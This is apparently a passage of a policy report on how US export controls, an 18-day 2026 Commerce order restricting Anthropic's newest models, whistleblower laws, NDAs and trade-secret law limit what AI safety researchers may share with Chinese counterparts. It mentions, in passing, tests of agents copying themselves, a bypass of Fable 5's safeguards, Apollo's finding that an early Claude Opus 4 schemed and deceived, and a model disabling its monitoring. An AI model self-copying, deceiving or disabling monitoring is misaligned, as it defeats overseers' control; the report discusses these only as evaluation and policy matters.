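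**(b) An unpublished evaluation method.** An example is a test of whether an agent will try to copy itself to another server. If the company intends to publish the method and has put no restrictions on it, the method is probably fundamental research and she may share it. If the company is keeping it proprietary, the method is subject to the EAR but probably EAR99, so she would still need no licence to share it with these listeners. This conclusion is fairly secure for a test of deception or self-copying, but much less so for a hacking evaluation that contains working attack techniques, because these may count as technology for developing intrusion software.

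**(c) A private test set on biological risk.** She should not hand this over without a formal classification. Because the company keeps the set private, neither exclusion covers it as a whole. Many of the questions may repeat published textbook biology, but others may include unpublished steps for growing or modifying a listed pathogen, and sending those to China would probably require a licence. A file of 300 questions could easily contain both kinds, so neither she nor her Chinese colleagues could tell from its title whether sending it required a licence. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep test data private. A Chinese developer could use one to learn its model's score without receiving the questions, though the company would still have to check that the arrangement released nothing controlled.

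**(d) Model weights.** If anyone can already download the weights without restrictions, she can share them. For a closed frontier model, she should assume that she needs written clearance from BIS. The legal basis for that advice is unsettled, because the old worldwide control is being withdrawn and the classification of closed weights as EAR99 is untested. She might well be able to share a small closed model with this university without a licence. She should settle this before she travels, because carrying the weights to Singapore on a laptop is an export even if she never opens the laptop there.

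**(e) The method from (b), offered to BAAI.** If the company is keeping the method proprietary, she needs a licence and will probably not get one. If the method qualifies as fundamental research or has already appeared online, it is not subject to the EAR and she may share it with BAAI. The legal answer therefore depends on the company's publication plans, which the BAAI scientist cannot see and the American may not know. The most reliable solution is to publish first. It is also unclear how vague a description must be before it no longer counts as "technology" under the EAR. Saying "We give the agent a chance to copy itself and watch what it does" is surely safe, but sharing the full set of prompts is not.

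### European and British rules

A European or British researcher would face narrower rules. The EU's dual-use regulation and its British counterpart also exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, and their control lists largely match the American one because all three draw on the same international agreements. Neither has a general deemed export rule, so a lecturer in Paris or London can usually explain technology to a Chinese student in the room without exporting it. Emailing a controlled file to China is an export, but a face-to-face explanation in Singapore normally is not. Rules on technical assistance can still apply if the explanation would support weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Neither system has a close equivalent of the US Entity List, which can require a licence to share technology with a named laboratory even if that technology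 is not on the control list. A British researcher could often give BAAI a method that the American could not, provided it contained no American technology, which remains subject to American rules abroad.

### When organisers forbid more than the law does

Caution about export rules can extend even to peer review. In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. Later that month the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes many leading engineering journals, told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers before publication. Reviewers see unpublished work, and IEEE feared that sending it to Huawei employees would be an unlicensed export. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from IEEE posts. In early June, after the Commerce Department clarified the position, IEEE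 announced that it had lifted the restrictions.

The regulation already supported this answer. Since 2016, section 734.7 has treated a manuscript as published when its author submits it to "domestic or foreign" reviewers in the hope of publication. IEEE had lawyers and could contact the department directly, yet it first excluded people whom the rules allowed it to include. A small charity running a safety workshop has neither advantage. It also has little to gain from inviting Zhipu and fears a severe penalty, so it may quietly leave Zhipu off the guest list, with no public reversal afterward.

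One episode cannot show how common such decisions are, and this one lasted only days, but it helped prompt a lasting remedy. In 2022, Commerce exempted some unpublished technology released while writing a technical standard meant for publication, even if listed organisations take part. It broadened the exemption in 2024. An American company that wants to discuss evaluation methods with BAAI could therefore try to do so in a standards body. The exemption does not cover safety discussions in general, and it excludes some national security technology.

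### Reasons for silence when the law allows speech

A legal exchange can still be a mistake. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in technical cooperation between rivals. Such cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about something other than AI, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

Evaluation methods illustrate the second risk. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it perform significantly better on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good numerical test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a target. An example of the third risk is a joint study of AI-enabled attacks on power grids, which might require each side to explain the weak points of its grid. Sabotage becomes possible when partners get access to each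 other's models or build software together, since one could plant a backdoor.

These risks vary widely by subject. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to share than methods for verifying claims about AI systems, but they find little danger in sharing tests for false or biased content, or general software for running evaluations. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a high risk in their analysis is a reason for care but does not determine whether an exchange is worthwhile.

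RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and recommends mostly avoiding technical subjects. It points out that safety research can also improve capabilities. Training a model on human ratings makes it behave better by the raters' standards, which could be the Chinese Communist Party's. Developers can turn a hacking test into training material. Research into how models work internally is aimed mainly at safety but has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips.

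RAND also worries that making technology safer can encourage riskier use. During the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic idea of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials later declined to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. More reliable AI might similarly encourage China to use it in military systems that are still not reliable enough. RAND therefore favours discussing risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting, where it thinks the United States could learn from China's experience. It concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques anyway, but argues that a delay of a few months could matter if AI progress becomes very fast.

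Sheehan does not mention the RAND commentary, but he in effect answers it by arguing for the exchange of techniques that add far more to safety than to capability. He would keep the more sensitive exchanges for the government dialogue and leave the rest to unofficial meetings. He adds that America's lead in safety testing may not last, so if the United States habitually refuses technical exchanges, it could eventually miss out on Chinese discoveries. He also warns that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will tend to assume there are none.

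Sheehan's approach seems better for the self-copying test in (b). The test reveals little that would make a model more useful, and both countries would suffer if an agent escaped. His approach gives the opposite answer for the hazardous biological test set. But it requires estimating both effects in advance, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. It also does little to address RAND's worry about Pakistan, because a technique that adds nothing to a model's abilities could still lead a general to trust the model too soon.

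The export rules help little with this judgement because they depend mainly on whether information is public, whether it is on a list and who will receive it. A company may therefore publish an unclassified technique that makes models more dangerous, which every laboratory in China may then read, but it needs a licence to show BAAI a harmless test that it has not published.

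## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use Anthropic's two newest AI models. The export rules that apply to the Singapore workshop mostly concern information that one person gives another, but under this order the government treated typing a question into a model on an American server and reading the reply as an export.

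The Commerce Department imposed the requirement in a letter to the company, known as an is-informed letter. These letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department does not publish the letters, and they often precede broader public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person worldwide instead of a few named customers.

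### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Mythos 5 was only for selected users, while Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, especially against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch testing by the US government, UK AISI and others, none of whom found a method that defeated all the safeguards.

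Officials then learned that researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's and the company's conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

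The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, that night.

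Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Lutnick did name a general risk, which a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes as a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain how they would use them. Reuters had obtained a copy of the letter by 15 June, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

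Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who could decide to restore access.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order in a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the exemption, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption did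 not cover Fable 5, which had extra safeguards and was less dangerous than Mythos 5, so Fable 5 remained unavailable to all customers for another four days.

The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the company promised in return to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to contribute to standards for later models. It also said it would let federal testers examine its most advanced models before release.

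### The two legal authorities

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR and section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code. Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, or serve their purposes. Section 4817 is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

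Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the order also covered people from Britain and Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear, but the firm knows of no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreign person. The government could reply that Anthropic did not know who its users were, so a Chinese intelligence officer could have posed as a Canadian customer. That reply is reasonable if the safeguards on Fable 5 were failing badly, which the two sides disputed.

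The House members pointed out that section 4817 requires public notice and consultation between agencies before the government identifies an emerging technology to control. They asked whether the department had done this and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. The letter arrived three days after Anthropic announced the models, which left little time for public notice.

It is also unclear what the controlled item was. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm adds that the letter did not identify what the models were needed to make or use, although the EAR's definition of technology depends on this.

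### Why a prompt may not be an export

Even if the department can control a model, it still has to show that using the model is an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model generates the answer on Anthropic's servers. The user receives the text of the answer, but never the model's weights or source code.

BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release of the model's technology.

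BIS had also taken this view of other online services in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that letting customers use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on them. An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but doing so in a private letter to one company gives other companies no warning.

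According to Harvard Law Review, the government will probably base its reply on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities this way. The government could argue that if people can recover much of a model's ability from its answers, giving them access to the model amounts to handing over the technology.

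The journal answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, with difficulty, yet the EAR does not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good, but it would be weaker if distillation proved much easier than reconstructing source code. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so the risk could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it would hardly justify banning a single question from a user in Toronto.

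The government's strongest argument concerns the models' answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that an answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This argument doesn't stretch the meaning of "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would cover detailed instructions for an attack and not help with a tax form, so it would have supported a much narrower order than Lutnick's letter, which restricted the models as a whole.

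### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

No court has decided whether the June order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company used Fable 5 to develop its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that losing the model caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm.

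Legion argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers and that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. It also argued that Fable's outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. That argument looks weaker because the protection is in the emergency sanctions statute, and the export control statute has no equivalent. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order.

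The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate banking committee. In mid-November WilmerHale reported that it had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

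Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power. The bill alone does not prove this, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. But BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, which strengthens the critics' argument.

Under the chip rule that BIS released on 16 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), published on 1 December, dates the rule 19 November, so it appears to be in force and the old worldwide control on model weights appears to have ended. Companies already above that amount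 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The November rule does not settle whether using a model is an export. BIS has departed from its earlier advice on cloud services, but only for large amounts of computing power. It justifies the change partly by treating a foreign data centre's use of American chips for a new, restricted purpose as a new transfer of the chips. This reasoning does not easily extend to Fable 5, because a model running on servers in the United States involves no exported hardware. The rule also gives BIS another power to send is-informed letters, about chips that might end up in restricted data centres. Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule.

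### Foreign staff at American laboratories

The June order also revived a debate about who may work on advanced models inside American companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models. Companies objected, and the proposal did not appear in the executive order on AI that President Trump issued in early June. In a separate memorandum about a week before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had instead told defence and intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help vetting their staff.

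A ban would affect a large share of the field. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In another count, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. Rozenshtein warns that such restrictions could exclude some of the people a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home.

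The Just Security article proposes that companies use technology control plans instead. These written procedures, long familiar in the defence and chip industries, set out who may see controlled information and under what conditions. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government blacklists. Those who test models for dangerous capabilities would undergo a closer review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards would face the strictest checks. Companies would also record staff prompts to internal models and the outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that is in none of the company's files.

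This seems much better than a general ban, but it would still exclude some Chinese researchers from safety work. Existing exemptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, while no comparable exemption covers Chinese citizens. The rules on military technology are stricter, and the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Since a company cannot always predict which rules a model's answer will fall under, it may have to keep some employees out of certain tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Some of the people best able to explain these tests in Chinese to a Chinese audience might then never have worked on them.

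### What the order means for a safety dialogue

Suppose the American in Singapore had planned to let her colleagues put questions from a published safety test to Fable 5. On 11 June, she could have let guests from a Chinese university that is not on any US list do this without an export licence. From the evening of 12 June, she would have needed a licence for them. A British tester would also have counted as a foreign person and required a licence, even if he worked for UK AISI, which had helped test the model's safeguards before launch.

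She could still have presented the published test results, because the order restricted the models and not public information about them. It is less clear whether she could have read out a new answer from the model. If providing access to the model counted as an export, her company's lawyers might well have told her not to.

The order's legal theory would also complicate one of the more promising ways to test models jointly. A company that will not share its weights can let a foreign tester query the model remotely, while the company records the queries and cuts off access if something goes wrong. If remote access is an export, this may need a licence. No court had rejected the theory when the government lifted the June order, so a company planning such a test with a Chinese institute would be wise to ask BIS first.

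Allied governments also have reason to be cautious. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. A British or Canadian organiser who builds a joint exercise around an American model now has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

Neither an American company nor a Chinese researcher can therefore reliably predict what officials will treat as a security matter. "Unacceptable risk" in the American rule is hardly more precise than "national security and interests" in China's Counter-Espionage Law, and officials in both countries can restrict something that was not previously on any list.

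The American company, however, gets a warning before it can be punished under an is-informed letter, so Anthropic risked penalties only if it kept providing the models to foreigners after the letter arrived. A Chinese researcher may learn that her information was sensitive only when investigators question her about a past conversation, and they can argue that she should have known. She also faces the risk personally, whereas Lutnick addressed his demand to a company worth almost a trillion dollars.

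Outsiders could also challenge the American order openly. Anthropic announced and criticised it within hours, Bloomberg published the text four days after it arrived, and Legion sued the Commerce Secretary a week after that. The department withdrew the order on the eighteenth day. In China, a national security review decision under the Data Security Law is final, and a researcher who publicly criticised the authorities for silencing her would take a further risk.

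This openness made it easier to find out what the rule was, but not to predict the next order. The department reversed its decision after private negotiations in which Anthropic made commitments, and no judge or published standard limits what the department can do next time. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that Lutnick had reserved the right, in his 26 June letter, to adjust the licence requirements again.

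The Next Web notes that most export control disputes play out quietly within BIS. This one was also unusually public, because Anthropic had to switch off a product that it says hundreds of millions of people could use. If a similar letter stopped a small joint test with one Chinese institute, few people would notice, and the Chinese scientists might never learn why the Americans had pulled out.

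## Nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets at AI companies

Orders like the one of June 2026 are rare, but an American engineer ordinarily needs her employer's permission to describe an unpublished safety test. AI companies normally have staff sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal specified information, and trade-secret law protects some of the same information even without a contract. Since 2024, new laws have made it safer for employees to report dangers to the authorities, but none clearly protects an employee who privately tells a researcher in China about a danger.

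### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise to keep the company's information confidential and not to criticise the company (non-disparagement). Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, its reporter wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement breached it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

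A second Vox report described two cases in which people had seven days to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). *OpenAI Fallout* quotes a CNBC report that the company would also drop the ban from its standard exit papers.

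OpenAI kept the duty of confidentiality. A former employee could now tell a workshop, without risking her equity, that OpenAI neglected safety, but she still could not support the claim by describing an unpublished test. This restriction matters more to a dialogue with Chinese researchers than the one OpenAI withdrew, because they would learn little from an accusation without evidence.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, as SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reports. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly concern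 illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles. Companies should not forbid criticism over risks or punish it by withholding vested benefits. They should provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should let staff raise concerns publicly if trade secrets stay protected. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The independent organisation could in principle be foreign, but the letter only asked for promises and created no legal rights.

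### To whom whistleblower laws protect disclosure

In September 2025, the California Legislature went further with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or violations, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

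The protected recipients under the law are California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Chinese scientists and UK AISI officials are not on the list. CAISI should count as a federal authority because it is part of the Commerce Department. An engineer could therefore tell CAISI about a dangerous flaw, and American officials could then decide whether to warn their Chinese counterparts.

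The protection is also narrow within California, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. An engineer who learns of the same danger while working on advertising would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the law a step forward but argues that its protections fall short.

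| Law | Position in late 2026 | Who may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and colleagues able to act |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | In force | Any individual | US federal, state or local officials, or an attorney, in confidence |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; covers breaches of the EU's AI Act | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
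| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in the US Senate | Employees and contractors | Mainly US authorities, Congress and supervisors |

The European rules come closest to protecting disclosure to a foreigner. A worker may go public if she has already reported a breach and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. Chinese researchers can then read what she discloses. But a briefing at an invitation-only workshop is not a public disclosure, so a European engineer would be safer publishing her warning than sharing it privately with a Chinese colleague.

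The federal immunity in the table comes from the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*. It lets someone report a suspected violation of the law by disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an American official or an attorney, but not to a foreign official.

Six senators introduced the federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025. Its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive NDAs discourages whistleblowers, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have backed him. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed no action since the bill went to committee the day it was introduced. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends. Even if it passed, the bill would not help a dialogue participant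 much, because it encourages employees to report, among other dangers, security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology, and a company might describe an unauthorised talk to a Chinese laboratory in those terms.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

SB 53's publication requirements are more useful to a Chinese researcher than its whistleblower rules, because anyone in Beijing can read the published documents. Developers above the computing threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

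A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of a redacted report therefore at least learn that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, while under OpenAI's old exit agreement even the agreement's existence was secret. But the duty covers only summaries, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

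The law does much less to spread information about incidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports to the Office are exempt from public records requests. California may pass them to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. From January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information. A Chinese developer might learn from that report that several companies had lost control of an agent, but not which flaw to look for in its own product.

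### Contracts with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could tell foreign researchers much more than an anonymised summary contains, but they also sign contracts. These contracts differ between companies and are seldom public. The most important terms for a dialogue are whether the evaluator may publish, whether the company reviews the report first, and what the company may remove.

METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, has disclosed some of the terms on which it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. METR worked under an NDA, and OpenAI showed it the model's internal reasoning and answered questions about the model's development. When METR published the assessment in August 2025, it told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because of the sensitive information involved. It said this was not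 true of the other reports on its website.

METR agreed to let OpenAI approve what it published in exchange for unusually good access. Readers knew that OpenAI could have removed material but could not tell whether it had. Without the NDA, METR would probably have seen less and had less to report.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, often has its findings published in developers' system cards. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so readily. Companies therefore sometimes publish damaging findings, but when a finding appears only in a system card, readers depend on the developer's willingness to include it.

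In May 2024 UK AISI published test results for five leading models, using colour codes in place of company names. It reported that several of the models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. Chinese readers learned something about the general state of the technology, but not which company's model had produced which result.

At a workshop in Singapore, an evaluator could usually explain methods she had developed herself, since her organisation owns them. She would normally need the developer's permission to share results from an unreleased model. The developer could make this much easier by agreeing beforehand on a list of findings she may discuss.

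In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These embedded evaluators should see more than visitors who test a model for a few weeks, but their access does not by itself allow them to publish what they find. Their contracts would help a foreign dialogue most if they set a deadline for the company's review, limited redactions to stated grounds, and let the evaluators tell readers when they disagreed with a redaction.

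### Trade secrets and the Ding case

Someone who breaks an NDA normally risks dismissal or a lawsuit. Stealing a trade secret is also a crime, and in 2026 a federal court in San Francisco sentenced a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, to prison for it.

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the 2025 indictment cited more than 1,000 files, some of them on Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company he founded touted experience with Google's platform in a document and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

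Prosecutors charged him with two crimes, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*. Economic espionage means knowingly taking or passing on a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The maximum penalty for an individual is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison and requires no link to a foreign state. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that doing so would harm the owner.

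In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as reasoning that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. In the judge's view, the evidence suggested only that Ding had later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

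On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The sentence was far below the statutory maximum but above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

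Explaining a safety test at a workshop is very different from secretly copying files to build a business, but in one respect the espionage law fits the workshop better than it fitted Ding. U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes a foreign instrumentality as any institution, company or association that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, among other links. A Chinese state university or government-backed laboratory could well qualify. The espionage offence also requires only a benefit of some kind, while the theft offence requires an economic benefit. An engineer who shares her employer's secret method with a state university purely to make AI safer might therefore be easier to charge with espionage, the graver crime, than with theft.

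Prosecutors would still have to prove that the method was a trade secret, that she knowingly shared it without permission, and that she intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, institution or agent covered by the law. A case over one safety talk seems unlikely. Chinese-born researchers may be less reassured. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that the judge said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

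### When a safety method is a trade secret

The legal definition of a trade secret covers all kinds of scientific and technical information, including methods, techniques and procedures, with no exception for safety. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out.

Suppose a company discovers how to train a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents but lets nearly all innocent chemistry questions through. Customers would prefer its model to one that often refuses harmless questions, and a competitor would save months of work by learning the method. If the company keeps the method secret, it could easily qualify as a trade secret. It is less clear whether a test result alone would qualify, since a competitor might gain little from learning that a model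 tried to switch off its monitoring in three of 100 runs. An engineer's NDA would probably forbid her to mention the result anyway.

Companies and courts can disagree about what qualifies as a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers denied that the documents he took were trade secrets. He was convicted despite this argument. An engineer who plans to speak at a workshop can ask her employer for written permission, which settles both the contract and the trade-secret question without her having to predict what a court would decide.

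A company's permission to share information does not remove export controls, which can depend on the recipient's immigration status. Ding had become a US permanent resident in 2021, the year before he began copying files, so Google needed no deemed-export licence to show him its technology. Trade-secret law applied to him regardless of his nationality or immigration status.

### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

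Companies also keep secrets from their paying customers. Many recent models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the trace, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the raw trace for signs of manipulation, which works best if the company does not train the model to make its reasoning presentable.

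The competitive worry is distillation, the training of one model on another's output. A trace from a maths problem shows how the model broke the problem down, found a mistake and tried again, so a second model can learn the procedure as well as the result.

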